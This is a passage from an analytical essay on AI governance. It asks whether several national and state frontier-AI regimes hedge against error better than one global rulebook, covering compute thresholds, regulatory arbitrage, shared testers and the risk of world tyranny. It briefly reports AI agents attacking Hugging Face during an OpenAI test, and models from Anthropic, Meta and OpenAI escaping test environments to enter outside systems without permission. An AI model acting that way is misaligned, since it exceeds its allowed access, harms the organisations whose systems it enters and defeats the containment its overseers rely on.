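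Both incidents support the claim that a developer's internal work can harm people whose governments have no say over that work, but they do not support the rest of the opponents' argument. Neither was irreversible, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control of their systems, and Australia decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Nor has anyone traced either incident to a developer choosing a lax jurisdiction. OpenAI is based in California, which had one of the few laws in the world written specifically for frontier developers. The company failed to isolate and monitor its agents adequately, and a worldwide rulebook modelled on California's law would have left the same gap everywhere.

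OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". This slightly supports the case for regulatory diversity, because regulators can learn from lesser failures before an irreversible one. But the warning came from an accident, and California's law does not require companies to tell foreign governments about the next accident.

### Would developers move to escape strict rules?

*Regulatory arbitrage* means choosing where or how to operate in order to avoid a rule. Lancieri and colleagues analyse it as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces its rule more aggressively, for example by applying the rule to conduct abroad. Finally, a company may withdraw from the market. Within one country, this can end in no regulation, compliance, partial evasion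 or withdrawal.

When several governments regulate AI, each has to worry about driving companies away, and companies can use this to bargain for weaker rules. Lancieri and colleagues think technology companies have already captured Ireland's privacy regulator and used it to block enforcement of EU privacy law. They describe four possible global outcomes, each of which would have a different effect on harms that spread.

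| Outcome | How it comes about | What it would mean for harm that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries regulate at home and accept some evasion | The weakest regime able to host the activity decides |
| International harmonisation | Differences become so costly that governments agree common rules or recognise each other's | Fewer gaps, but a shared error applies everywhere |
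| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one powerful market's rules worldwide | Safer products, but no control over models that nobody sells in that market |
| Global fragmentation | Countries insist on their own AI systems whatever the cost | Fewer products cross borders, but stolen weights and cyberattacks still can |

Governments therefore face what *AI regulation* presents as the central trade-off. If they tolerate differences and keep trade open, companies can exploit the gaps. If they close their markets to stop this, companies have to build separate products and lose economies of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to guard their independence in areas such as training data and computing infrastructure, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They worry most that companies will bring about harmonisation by persuading every government to adopt the same weak rules. Rajan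 and Howell would presumably dislike that outcome too, since it is a single rulebook.

There is little evidence so far that frontier developers move to escape safety rules. Marwala warns in UNU's article that they might, but names no developer that has. Delaying launches in Europe is a different kind of avoidance. When a company withholds a chatbot from Europeans, those Europeans lose its benefits and avoid the harms confined to places where it is used, but they remain exposed to anything dangerous that the company does at home.

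Developers also have little reason to look for an obscure haven while the United States keeps its federal rules light. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. On this view, the weakest regime that matters could be the United States, which already hosts most of the industry.

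### Would governments loosen their rules to keep up?

A developer does not have to move to escape strict rules if its own government relaxes them for fear of falling behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds this belief among both politicians and companies. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

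Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that a lead would not last, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

An example shows why the length of the lead matters. Suppose two rival states are deciding whether to drop their safety rules. If only one does, it gains 1 unit for each month its lead lasts, and its rival loses the same amount. Each state that drops its rules also creates a risk equivalent to a loss of 10 units for itself and 10 for its rival.

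If deregulating alone gives a state a 24-month lead, each state does better by deregulating, whatever its rival does. It gains 14 units rather than nothing if the rival keeps its rules, and loses 20 rather than 34 if the rival drops them. Both therefore deregulate, neither gets a lead, and each loses 20. If the lead is only seven months, a state that deregulates alone loses 3 units, and one that copies a deregulating rival loses 20 rather than 17, so both do better by keeping their rules. The break-even point is a lead of ten months.

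If Abiri is right that leads are short, governments are harming themselves by mistake, and better information might be enough to stop them. But if leads are long, each government is acting sensibly in its own interest, and only an enforceable agreement would help. Even a short lead could be worth more than the example assumes, because a country might use a few months to gain a military advantage or to have its AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

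The pressure to deregulate has not been overwhelming. The US federal government loosened its rules in 2025, but California and New York adopted new ones the same year, even though the companies most exposed to Chinese competition are based there. Statements by politicians and companies are also weak evidence of why a government deregulated, since it may have wanted to please a domestic industry and cited China as a convenient reason. Abiri himself thinks the belief persists partly because it serves companies that want to avoid oversight.

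### Where can anyone build frontier AI?

A lax country adds to the danger only if someone can build or run a dangerous model there. Most countries could abolish all their AI laws without gaining a frontier developer. Most notable models come from the United States and China, and chip supply is also concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make.

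This weakens the argument that every additional regime adds danger. At the error rates used earlier, five independent regimes would let 41% of dangerous activities go ahead somewhere. If only two of the five can host the activity, the figure is 19%. Because chip production is concentrated, a few governments also have a way to keep frontier training out of a lax country, by refusing to let their companies supply it. This would be harder to do to China, which makes its own, less advanced AI chips.

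The concentration of frontier training also makes the American and Chinese regimes far more important. For this training, the weakest regime is in practice the weaker of those two, and they are the countries that others would find hardest to restrain.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A state or criminal group that could never train a frontier model may still have enough servers to run one. Releasing the weights therefore increases the number of regimes that matter from about two to nearly all of them. A company can also operate across borders without releasing the weights by renting computers abroad, which gives the host country some power to intervene.

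### How long does a strict regime's lead protect anyone?

Suppose the leading developers work under a strict regime that forbids them to release the weights of a dangerous model. The ban keeps the model's capabilities away from everyone else until a developer under a laxer regime releases an equally capable model. The delay depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had downloadable weights, so the figure also roughly indicates how far open models lag. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated a shorter lag of about three months for open models from all countries.

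Both estimates compare general ability across many tests, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer. If the lag for hacking were three to seven months, open models would match the model behind the Hugging Face attack between roughly October 2026 and February 2027. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

A few months can help defenders who know what is coming. Software companies can repair a security flaw in days or weeks, and OpenAI told the maker of its package service about one of the flaws its agents had exploited. But a seven-month lag would protect much less against a model that could help design a pathogen, because developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes longer. Hospitals and water companies that run old software would also struggle to replace it in that time.

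A strict regime's rules can erase its developers' lead. If open models lag by seven months, a four-month delay for safety testing cuts the lead to three months, while an eight-month delay puts foreign developers a month ahead. From then on, the laxer regime governs the most capable models. This assumes the delay doesn't slow the followers. Many of them learn from the leaders' published research and train on output from the leaders' models, so they may slow down too, and the strict regime would then keep more of its lead.

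## Do today's AI regimes differ enough to work as a hedge?

The AI regimes in place in December 2026 differ greatly in how severely they can punish developers, but much less in which models they cover and what they require of developers. This similarity weakens them as a hedge, because rules that rely on the same measurements and documents will tend to fail together.

### What each regime requires

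The table covers only rules relevant to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The thresholds are based on the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. An *operation* is a single calculation, such as a multiplication.

| Regime | Trigger | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
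| California | More than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty and the fines also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
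| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York |
| White House accord | A company's signature | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public | A security assessment for services that could sway public opinion | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |
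| United Kingdom | None | Testing by a government institute, if the developer agrees | None |

Europe's law is the most demanding. The AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to look for dangerous abilities, partly by trying to make the models misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they meet the law. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of systemic-risk models.

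The three American state laws are very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says they share a "core regulatory template", and their definitions match almost word for word. Each addresses the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without human supervision, or evade control. Their errors will be so highly correlated that the three laws together are little better as a hedge than one.

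The sanctions do differ. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. California's largest fine for a single violation would be about 26 minutes' revenue. If regulators are wrong about how much pressure developers need, there is more than one level of penalty to compare.

The US federal government has no binding law of this kind. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before release. Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the scheme. Other governments can learn little from the scheme while it is unpublished.

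The White House accord followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new legal duties. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

China's binding rules on generative AI focus mainly on services for the public and the content they generate. Its work on catastrophic risk is mostly in standards and in frameworks that research laboratories have adopted. Britain has passed no law specifically for frontier models and relies on developers to let its AI Security Institute test their models.

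### One way of measuring danger

A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training computation at six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text would need

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's law would presume that this model poses systemic risk, while none of the three states' laws would cover it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but it uses the same measurement.

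Neither number marks a point at which models are known to become dangerous. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) says the EU's 10²⁵ was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, the competing demands of the European Parliament and the Commission. The American figure, 10²⁶, comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it as a threshold for reporting to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws use the same number. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds reference points near 10²⁶ in South Korea's AI law and in a Chinese standards committee's framework as well.

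All these thresholds fail if models become more capable without more training computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this can happen when a model uses more computation to answer. Better training methods have a similar effect. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, about the rate Epoch AI has estimated for language models in the past. The computation needed for an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would fall to the American threshold in eight months and to the European one in 35 months. Europe's lower threshold would cover such models for a little over two years longer, after which a developer could produce an equally dangerous model without triggering either threshold.

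A third route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output. An earlier version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate website, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The final act omits this rule, which would have covered some models that California's law does not, and defines a frontier model in practically the same way as California.

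The thresholds are somewhat less crude than this suggests. The state laws count computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. California's technology department must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definitions still fit. The EU has the best safeguard, because the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, though someone has to notice the model first. The flaw matters less for the leading companies, whose largest models are probably well above both thresholds, than for developers a few months behind them who release their weights.

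The revenue test is another weakness the states share. A company with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model while earning less than $500 million a year, and all three states would excuse it from publishing a safety framework. California and New York would still require it to report a critical incident, but they can fine only large developers for failing to do so. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. New York originally defined large developers by computation, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state has since adopted California's revenue figure.

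Regimes would be a better hedge if they used different kinds of evidence. One might measure the computation used to train a model, while another tested every widely used model, whatever its size, for its ability to help with a biological weapon. Both would make mistakes, but there would be no reason to expect them to misjudge the same models.

### Frameworks and testers in common

In California, a large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model's ability as a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine the developer for violating the framework. The state sets no limit of its own on how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to stop. The developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York and Illinois use the same design. The EU's code of practice also starts from a framework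 that the developer writes, but the Commission can challenge its contents.

According to California's findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Making the practice compulsory spared officials from inventing rules for a technology they understood less well than the companies did. But a developer can use largely the same framework in California, New York and the EU, so if it has overlooked a danger, every regulator receives a framework with the same gap. Frameworks differ between companies, as OpenAI's does from Google's, and separate regimes add little to that variety.

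Variety may shrink even between companies. Each state requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The companies behind the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards of their own. Shared standards may well spread good ideas, but Goodhart and Wagner warned that banks came to assess risks in similar ways partly because regulators promoted best practice.

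Illinois's audits will check compliance more than safety. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, along with an assessment of its internal controls. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Even so, an honest auditor could approve a company that had followed an inadequate framework.

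Qualified auditors are also scarce. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that audits start in 2028, which leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The accord adds to the demand by requiring each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, which leaves room for variety if enough competent firms exist.

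For now, several developers use the same few testers. One of them, the security company Irregular, ran tests in 2026 in which models from more than one company reached real systems outside the test. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. The magazine doesn't name the testers in the cases it covers.

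A fault in one tester's set-up can affect every company that hires it, as a fault in one rating agency's method once affected banks in many countries. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so companies can also make the same mistake without sharing a tester. A test that fails to contain a model may still measure its hacking ability correctly.

The greater danger for regulators would be a test that wrongly finds a model harmless. If several regimes rely on the same tester's report, they will all repeat its mistake. They are unlikely to all miss the same dangerous ability if each commissions its own test.

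### Do regulators follow one worldwide consensus?

This copying would not surprise the economist Robin Hanson. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks why dozens of competing countries restricted nuclear power and aviation in such similar ways. If one country gives up a useful technology, others ought to be keener to try it.

Hanson's answer is that influential people around the world talk to each other until they reach a consensus, and regulators then adopt it. A regulator who departs from what others do will get far more of the blame if something goes wrong. He compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed and then all acted on the agreement, because anyone who refused would lose status. Prestigious people have the most influence, and they often overrule the specialists.

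Hanson concludes that policy varies "far more across time than across space". The consensus may change suddenly, but at any moment most countries do much the same thing. He regrets this because he thinks the world tries far too few alternatives. He would probably like Howell's competition between sets of rules, but his argument implies that such competition is rare on any subject that influential people care about.

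One of Hanson's main examples was the response to covid-19. Health authorities first planned to treat it like earlier outbreaks, then most of the world changed course together and adopted lockdowns and masks. But there were more exceptions than he suggests. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and in 2021 Britain began deliberately infecting volunteers for research, a kind of trial that Hanson said every country had rejected. A few exceptions can be very informative, so countries may still learn from them even when most rules are similar.

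The training thresholds fit his account well. In an addition to the post, he suggests that the few countries able to pursue a new technology set the first standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere hesitate to depart from them. The United States hosted most frontier developers when it set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and that threshold is still in use, though the order that introduced it is no longer in force.

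American federal policy has also varied over time. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious attitude in two directives of June 2026, including an order on access to new models.

Hanson's thesis explains the technical definitions in these laws better than it explains why governments differ in their willingness to compel developers. As of December 2026, the EU can fine a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, while the US federal government relies on promises. The Trump administration treats its distance from European regulation as an advantage, so fear of standing out does not seem to restrain it.

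Rules may converge for reasons other than gossip among elites. A reader commenting on Hanson's post suggests that regulators may simply arrive at the same best practice. New York's amendments have a more ordinary explanation, which is that the governor negotiated them with legislators while the White House was complaining about a patchwork of state laws. The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A wrong rule shared across regimes weakens the hedge whatever the reason they share it, but rules that agree because the evidence supports them are less likely to be wrong.

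This affects how to read the growing international agreement on AI's gravest risks. The GCSP article lists four that recur in government documents, including those from the US and China: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems their operators cannot control. The article draws on a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants a global compact on these dangers and so has an interest in finding agreement.

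The regimes agree less about these risks than the article claims when it calls them undisputed. The three American state laws leave out large-scale persuasion, while the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers must assess. If manipulation turns out to be the worst of the four, Europe will have some experience of assessing it that other governments could learn from. But if the worst danger is a fifth that nobody has listed, the agreement will have led everyone to focus on other risks.

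Governments that share a list of risks can still write different rules. They could agree that AI-assisted bioweapons are a grave danger, for example, and try different ways of preventing them, such as screening DNA orders or restricting the release of model weights. In Callander and Harstad's model, however, districts with similar aims tend to wait for each other to experiment.

American states show the same tension on everyday uses of AI. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* defends state regulation against the complaint that the fifty states are all regulating differently. Of the 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025, it counts only 33 that regulate how private businesses develop or use AI, and it finds a broad consensus on the principles behind them. These findings are a good answer to companies worried about conflicting rules, but the consensus weakens the article's other argument,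 that states should remain free to serve as laboratories, because states can learn less from each other's laws when those laws follow the same principles.

### Do the rules last long enough to compare?

Different rules produce evidence only if they stay in force for a while, and some of the most ambitious AI rules have not taken effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, then delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the law in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it before any court ruled.

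Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on 14 May 2026. The privacy group EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado, and any state that hoped to learn from it, will now never find out whether the original would have been as burdensome as its critics feared or would have exposed discrimination that nobody would otherwise have found.

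The EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI, which cover some of the same uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The case for delay was reasonable because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Rules that nobody knows how to follow would not have produced useful evidence either.

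New York also amended its frontier AI law before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the law from the legislature's vote in June 2025 to the governor's signature in December and the final amendments the following March. Congress might still override the law. The original version set fines ten times as large as the final one, and if it had taken effect, researchers could have studied whether the larger fines made developers more careful.

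Where frontier rules have come into force, we have little to compare them with. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard because developers release the same models across the country. If so, a model sold in Texas will have gone through the same process as one sold in Illinois, so comparing the states' accident records could not show whether the process helped.

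Comparing regimes takes even longer when the disasters are rare. Suppose two separate regimes have yearly risks of a grave AI accident of 10% and 5%. Researchers would have to watch both for about 470 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If they counted lesser failures that were a hundred times as common, ten a year against five, they would need a little under five years, which is still more than twice as long as Colorado's law was on the books.

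California, New York and Illinois will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. But the three laws define these incidents so narrowly that there may be none in most years. To find out which approach works, regulators would also have to collect reports of smaller failures, such as the Medicare breach, and keep their rules steady for long enough to count them.

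## Could a single rulebook itself be the irreversible mistake?

Opponents of regulatory diversity are most persuasive about failures that spread and are irreversible. Defenders can reply that a single rulebook might itself be such a failure. A central body could permit something it should have banned, or fall under the control of the companies and governments it was meant to restrain. It could also change its rules too slowly, or grow into a tyrannical world government. In each case, no separate regime would be left to show that the rule was wrong or to offer an alternative.

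### Permission for everyone

If one laboratory's model can cause a catastrophe for everybody, a country with its own rules is harmed too. For that kind of harm, the single rulebook still does better in the earlier example, where it allowed 10% of dangerous activities and five separate regimes between them allowed 41%.

The reply works better for harms that fall on whoever adopts a technology. Suppose governments hand decisions about courts, taxes and armies to AI systems and, after some years, cannot take them back. If a single rulebook has a 10% chance of wrongly permitting this handover, there is a 10% chance that every country loses control of its own government. If five regimes each have the same chance of error and judge independently, the chance that all five make this mistake is 0.001%. Diversity is safer here, unless the countries that hand over control become strong enough to overpower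 those that refuse.

### Capture by companies or states

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental, labour and health bodies. They define centralisation as putting an issue under one institution. This differs slightly from a single rulebook, because countries could agree on one text and enforce it separately. They warn that a central body may be easier to capture, since lobbyists need to influence only one institution.

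Their example is corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the outside experts who reviewed the organisation's response found no evidence of malfeasance, though they criticised it for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret.

Separate bodies do not solve the problem either, because powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to all of them. Cihon and colleagues describe how poorer countries raised intellectual property at a UN trade body, and developed countries then moved the subject to a second organisation and later to the World Trade Organization (WTO), despite the poorer countries' protests.

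Corporate capture of a single rulebook is a greater worry for wrongful bans and monopoly than for wrongful permissions. A company that wants permission to build a dangerous model needs to win over only one government that can host it, which is easier when there are several. But to shut out its competitors, perhaps through licence conditions that only the largest developers can meet, a company would have to persuade every major regime separately, whereas with a central body it would have to succeed only once.

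Governments can capture a central body too. Cihon and his co-authors suggest that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank may simply have been American power in institutional form. The United States and China would probably have the most influence over an AI body, and it would most need to restrain their developers.

### Slow to agree and hard to change

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Trade talks have slowed as more countries have joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect agreement on AI to be especially difficult because a few countries have much more at stake than the others, and because companies know more than governments do.

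A rule that was right when negotiators wrote it can allow what it should forbid by the time they revise it. The Basel Committee took six years to approve its second accord. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, it halves nine times in that period. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations that just covered a dangerous model at the start would be about 500 times too high at the end.

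The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that a single rulebook can contain a mistake and later be corrected. It encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Cihon and his co-authors see the case as an argument for centralisation, because they blame the lack of any authority over both the ozone and the climate treaties. But it also shows that a nearly universal treaty can steer the world towards one flawed substitute for almost three decades.

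A central body can also do damage if it fails without collapsing. Cihon and colleagues fear that an ineffective one would block better efforts, and that the public failure of a flagship AI institution would discredit later proposals. They warn that locking in a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Separate institutions, they point out, would fail in the same way only if all of them broke at once. This comparison assumes that the institutions' faults are independent, which today's AI laws give little reason to expect.

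But the same researchers think that rigidity depends more on design than on centralisation itself. They recommend regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule ends on a set date unless the parties renew it. The Montreal Protocol stays flexible in another way, by letting its parties use a two-thirds vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without waiting for every country to ratify the change. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s, but by 1992 the parties had replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996.

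### Permanent tyranny

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, describes the gravest version of the danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer, and he answers that the Soviet Union and China softened when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Economic failure does not explain the change, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

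Caplan thinks these leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea has done. But it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and no outside power could remove it if it stagnated.

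Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raises the estimate to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1% if the number does not fall. The 0.1% is low almost by definition, because a world government would itself reduce the number of countries, so the contrast is less informative than it looks. The 25% is the figure that matters, and Caplan admits that it involves guesswork.

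Ilya Somin, a law professor at the same university, adds in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that people could not emigrate from a bad world government. He also argues that small yearly risks accumulate. If a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, he writes, the chance over a century would be 37%. That is actually the chance that it would survive (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the chance of dictatorship would be 63%. The corrected figure strengthens his argument, although the 1% is only an illustration. In an earlier version on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he acknowledged that no totalitarian movement had ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but replied that most of the world's people have never lived in such a democracy.

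Large obstacles stand between an AI treaty and this outcome. As 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign rivals, resistance at home, and political and social change. Somin himself puts the chance of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent" even if a world government already existed.

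Caplan's figures allow a rough comparison with the danger the rulebook is meant to prevent. Suppose adopting a single AI rulebook made a world government two percentage points more likely. At Caplan's figure of 25%, this would add half a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. If the two disasters were equally bad, the rulebook would be worth having as long as it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Someone who thinks frontier AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would readily accept that trade-off, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand would not.

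Caplan accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he doubts that such predictions of doom are usually right. In a 2008 post on the blog Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. The book's other threats included AI, but his doubts from 2008 are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

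Keeping many governments does not rule out tyranny either. According to a footnote in the chapter, Nick Bostrom, the book's co-editor, raised the possibility that a country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the others. Caplan answers that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models gives his answer some support, but a shorter lead might be enough if the leader's AI systems sped up their own development. In that case, an enforced limit on racing could reduce the risk of tyranny. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, argues more generally that anarchy has risks, as government does.

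### Was nuclear power wrongly banned?

Nuclear power is the usual example of a useful technology that regulators suppressed almost everywhere. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected reactors to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. These figures come from *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI. The essay attributes the shortfall to safety rules that grew stricter until new plants no longer made economic sense. No American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023.

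The American rules may also have damaged research in other countries. AI Impacts argues that innovation clusters in a few places and usually does not move abroad when regulation stifles it. New Chinese reactors still use designs from before 1970. One of them, an experimental reactor cooled by molten salt, produces 2 megawatts of heat and follows the design of an American reactor that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s.

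But nuclear power never had a single rulebook, and it was never banned worldwide. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China has built more than fifty. Reactors still produce nearly a tenth of the world's electricity. Regulation was also only one cause of the American decline. After 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and natural gas later became cheap.

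The nuclear example therefore partly supports both sides. Separate regimes did not stop many countries from turning against nuclear power at around the same time, a pattern that puzzled Hanson. But they left a few countries free to continue, and any government that wants reactors today can hire French, South Korean or Chinese engineers. If a binding worldwide ban had been imposed in 1980, that government would have had to train engineers from scratch.

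The loss was partly irreversible. The technology is still available, but the deaths from coal plants that ran in place of reactors cannot be undone, and there may have been many. Two climate scientists at NASA, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, so more reactors would presumably have prevented more deaths. Countries can also lose skills during a long pause. The two reactors that Georgia completed in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original budget, partly because American companies had lost the skills to build them.

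A wrongful ban of this kind is harmful, but the world can recover from it. The same would usually be true of a wrongful ban on AI. If AI could find medicines that saved 100,000 lives a year, a mistaken twenty-year ban would lead to two million preventable deaths, but people born afterwards would still get the medicines.

The exception would be if, during the wait, a disaster happened that AI would have prevented. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom AI Impacts quotes, puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thinks a world without AI has at least a 50% chance of ending up dead or in steep decline within a century. On those figures, a permanent ban would be the worse mistake. AI Impacts replies that none of the dangers he lists, such as engineered pandemics and economic stagnation, comes close to 50%. Alexander is open to short, carefully designed pauses, which he thinks could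 greatly improve the chance of AI going well without adding too much to the risk of social collapse.

### How far is an AI treaty from a world government?

Caplan and Somin write about governments with power over everything, whereas most proposals for common AI rules cover a few dangerous activities. Somin argues that countries can deal with global problems without a world government. He cites the Montreal Protocol and the WTO as successes, and thinks a handful of major powers can usually agree because each knows that the arrangement would fail without its participation. Frontier AI fits that description well, since two countries produce most of the notable models. But he adds that strong international institutions can effectively become a world state.

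A narrow rule might expand over time. AI Impacts quotes two critics of an AI pause, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who fear that enforcing one would eventually take a global police state, because as training methods improve, a dangerous model would need less and less computation, until someone could build one at home.

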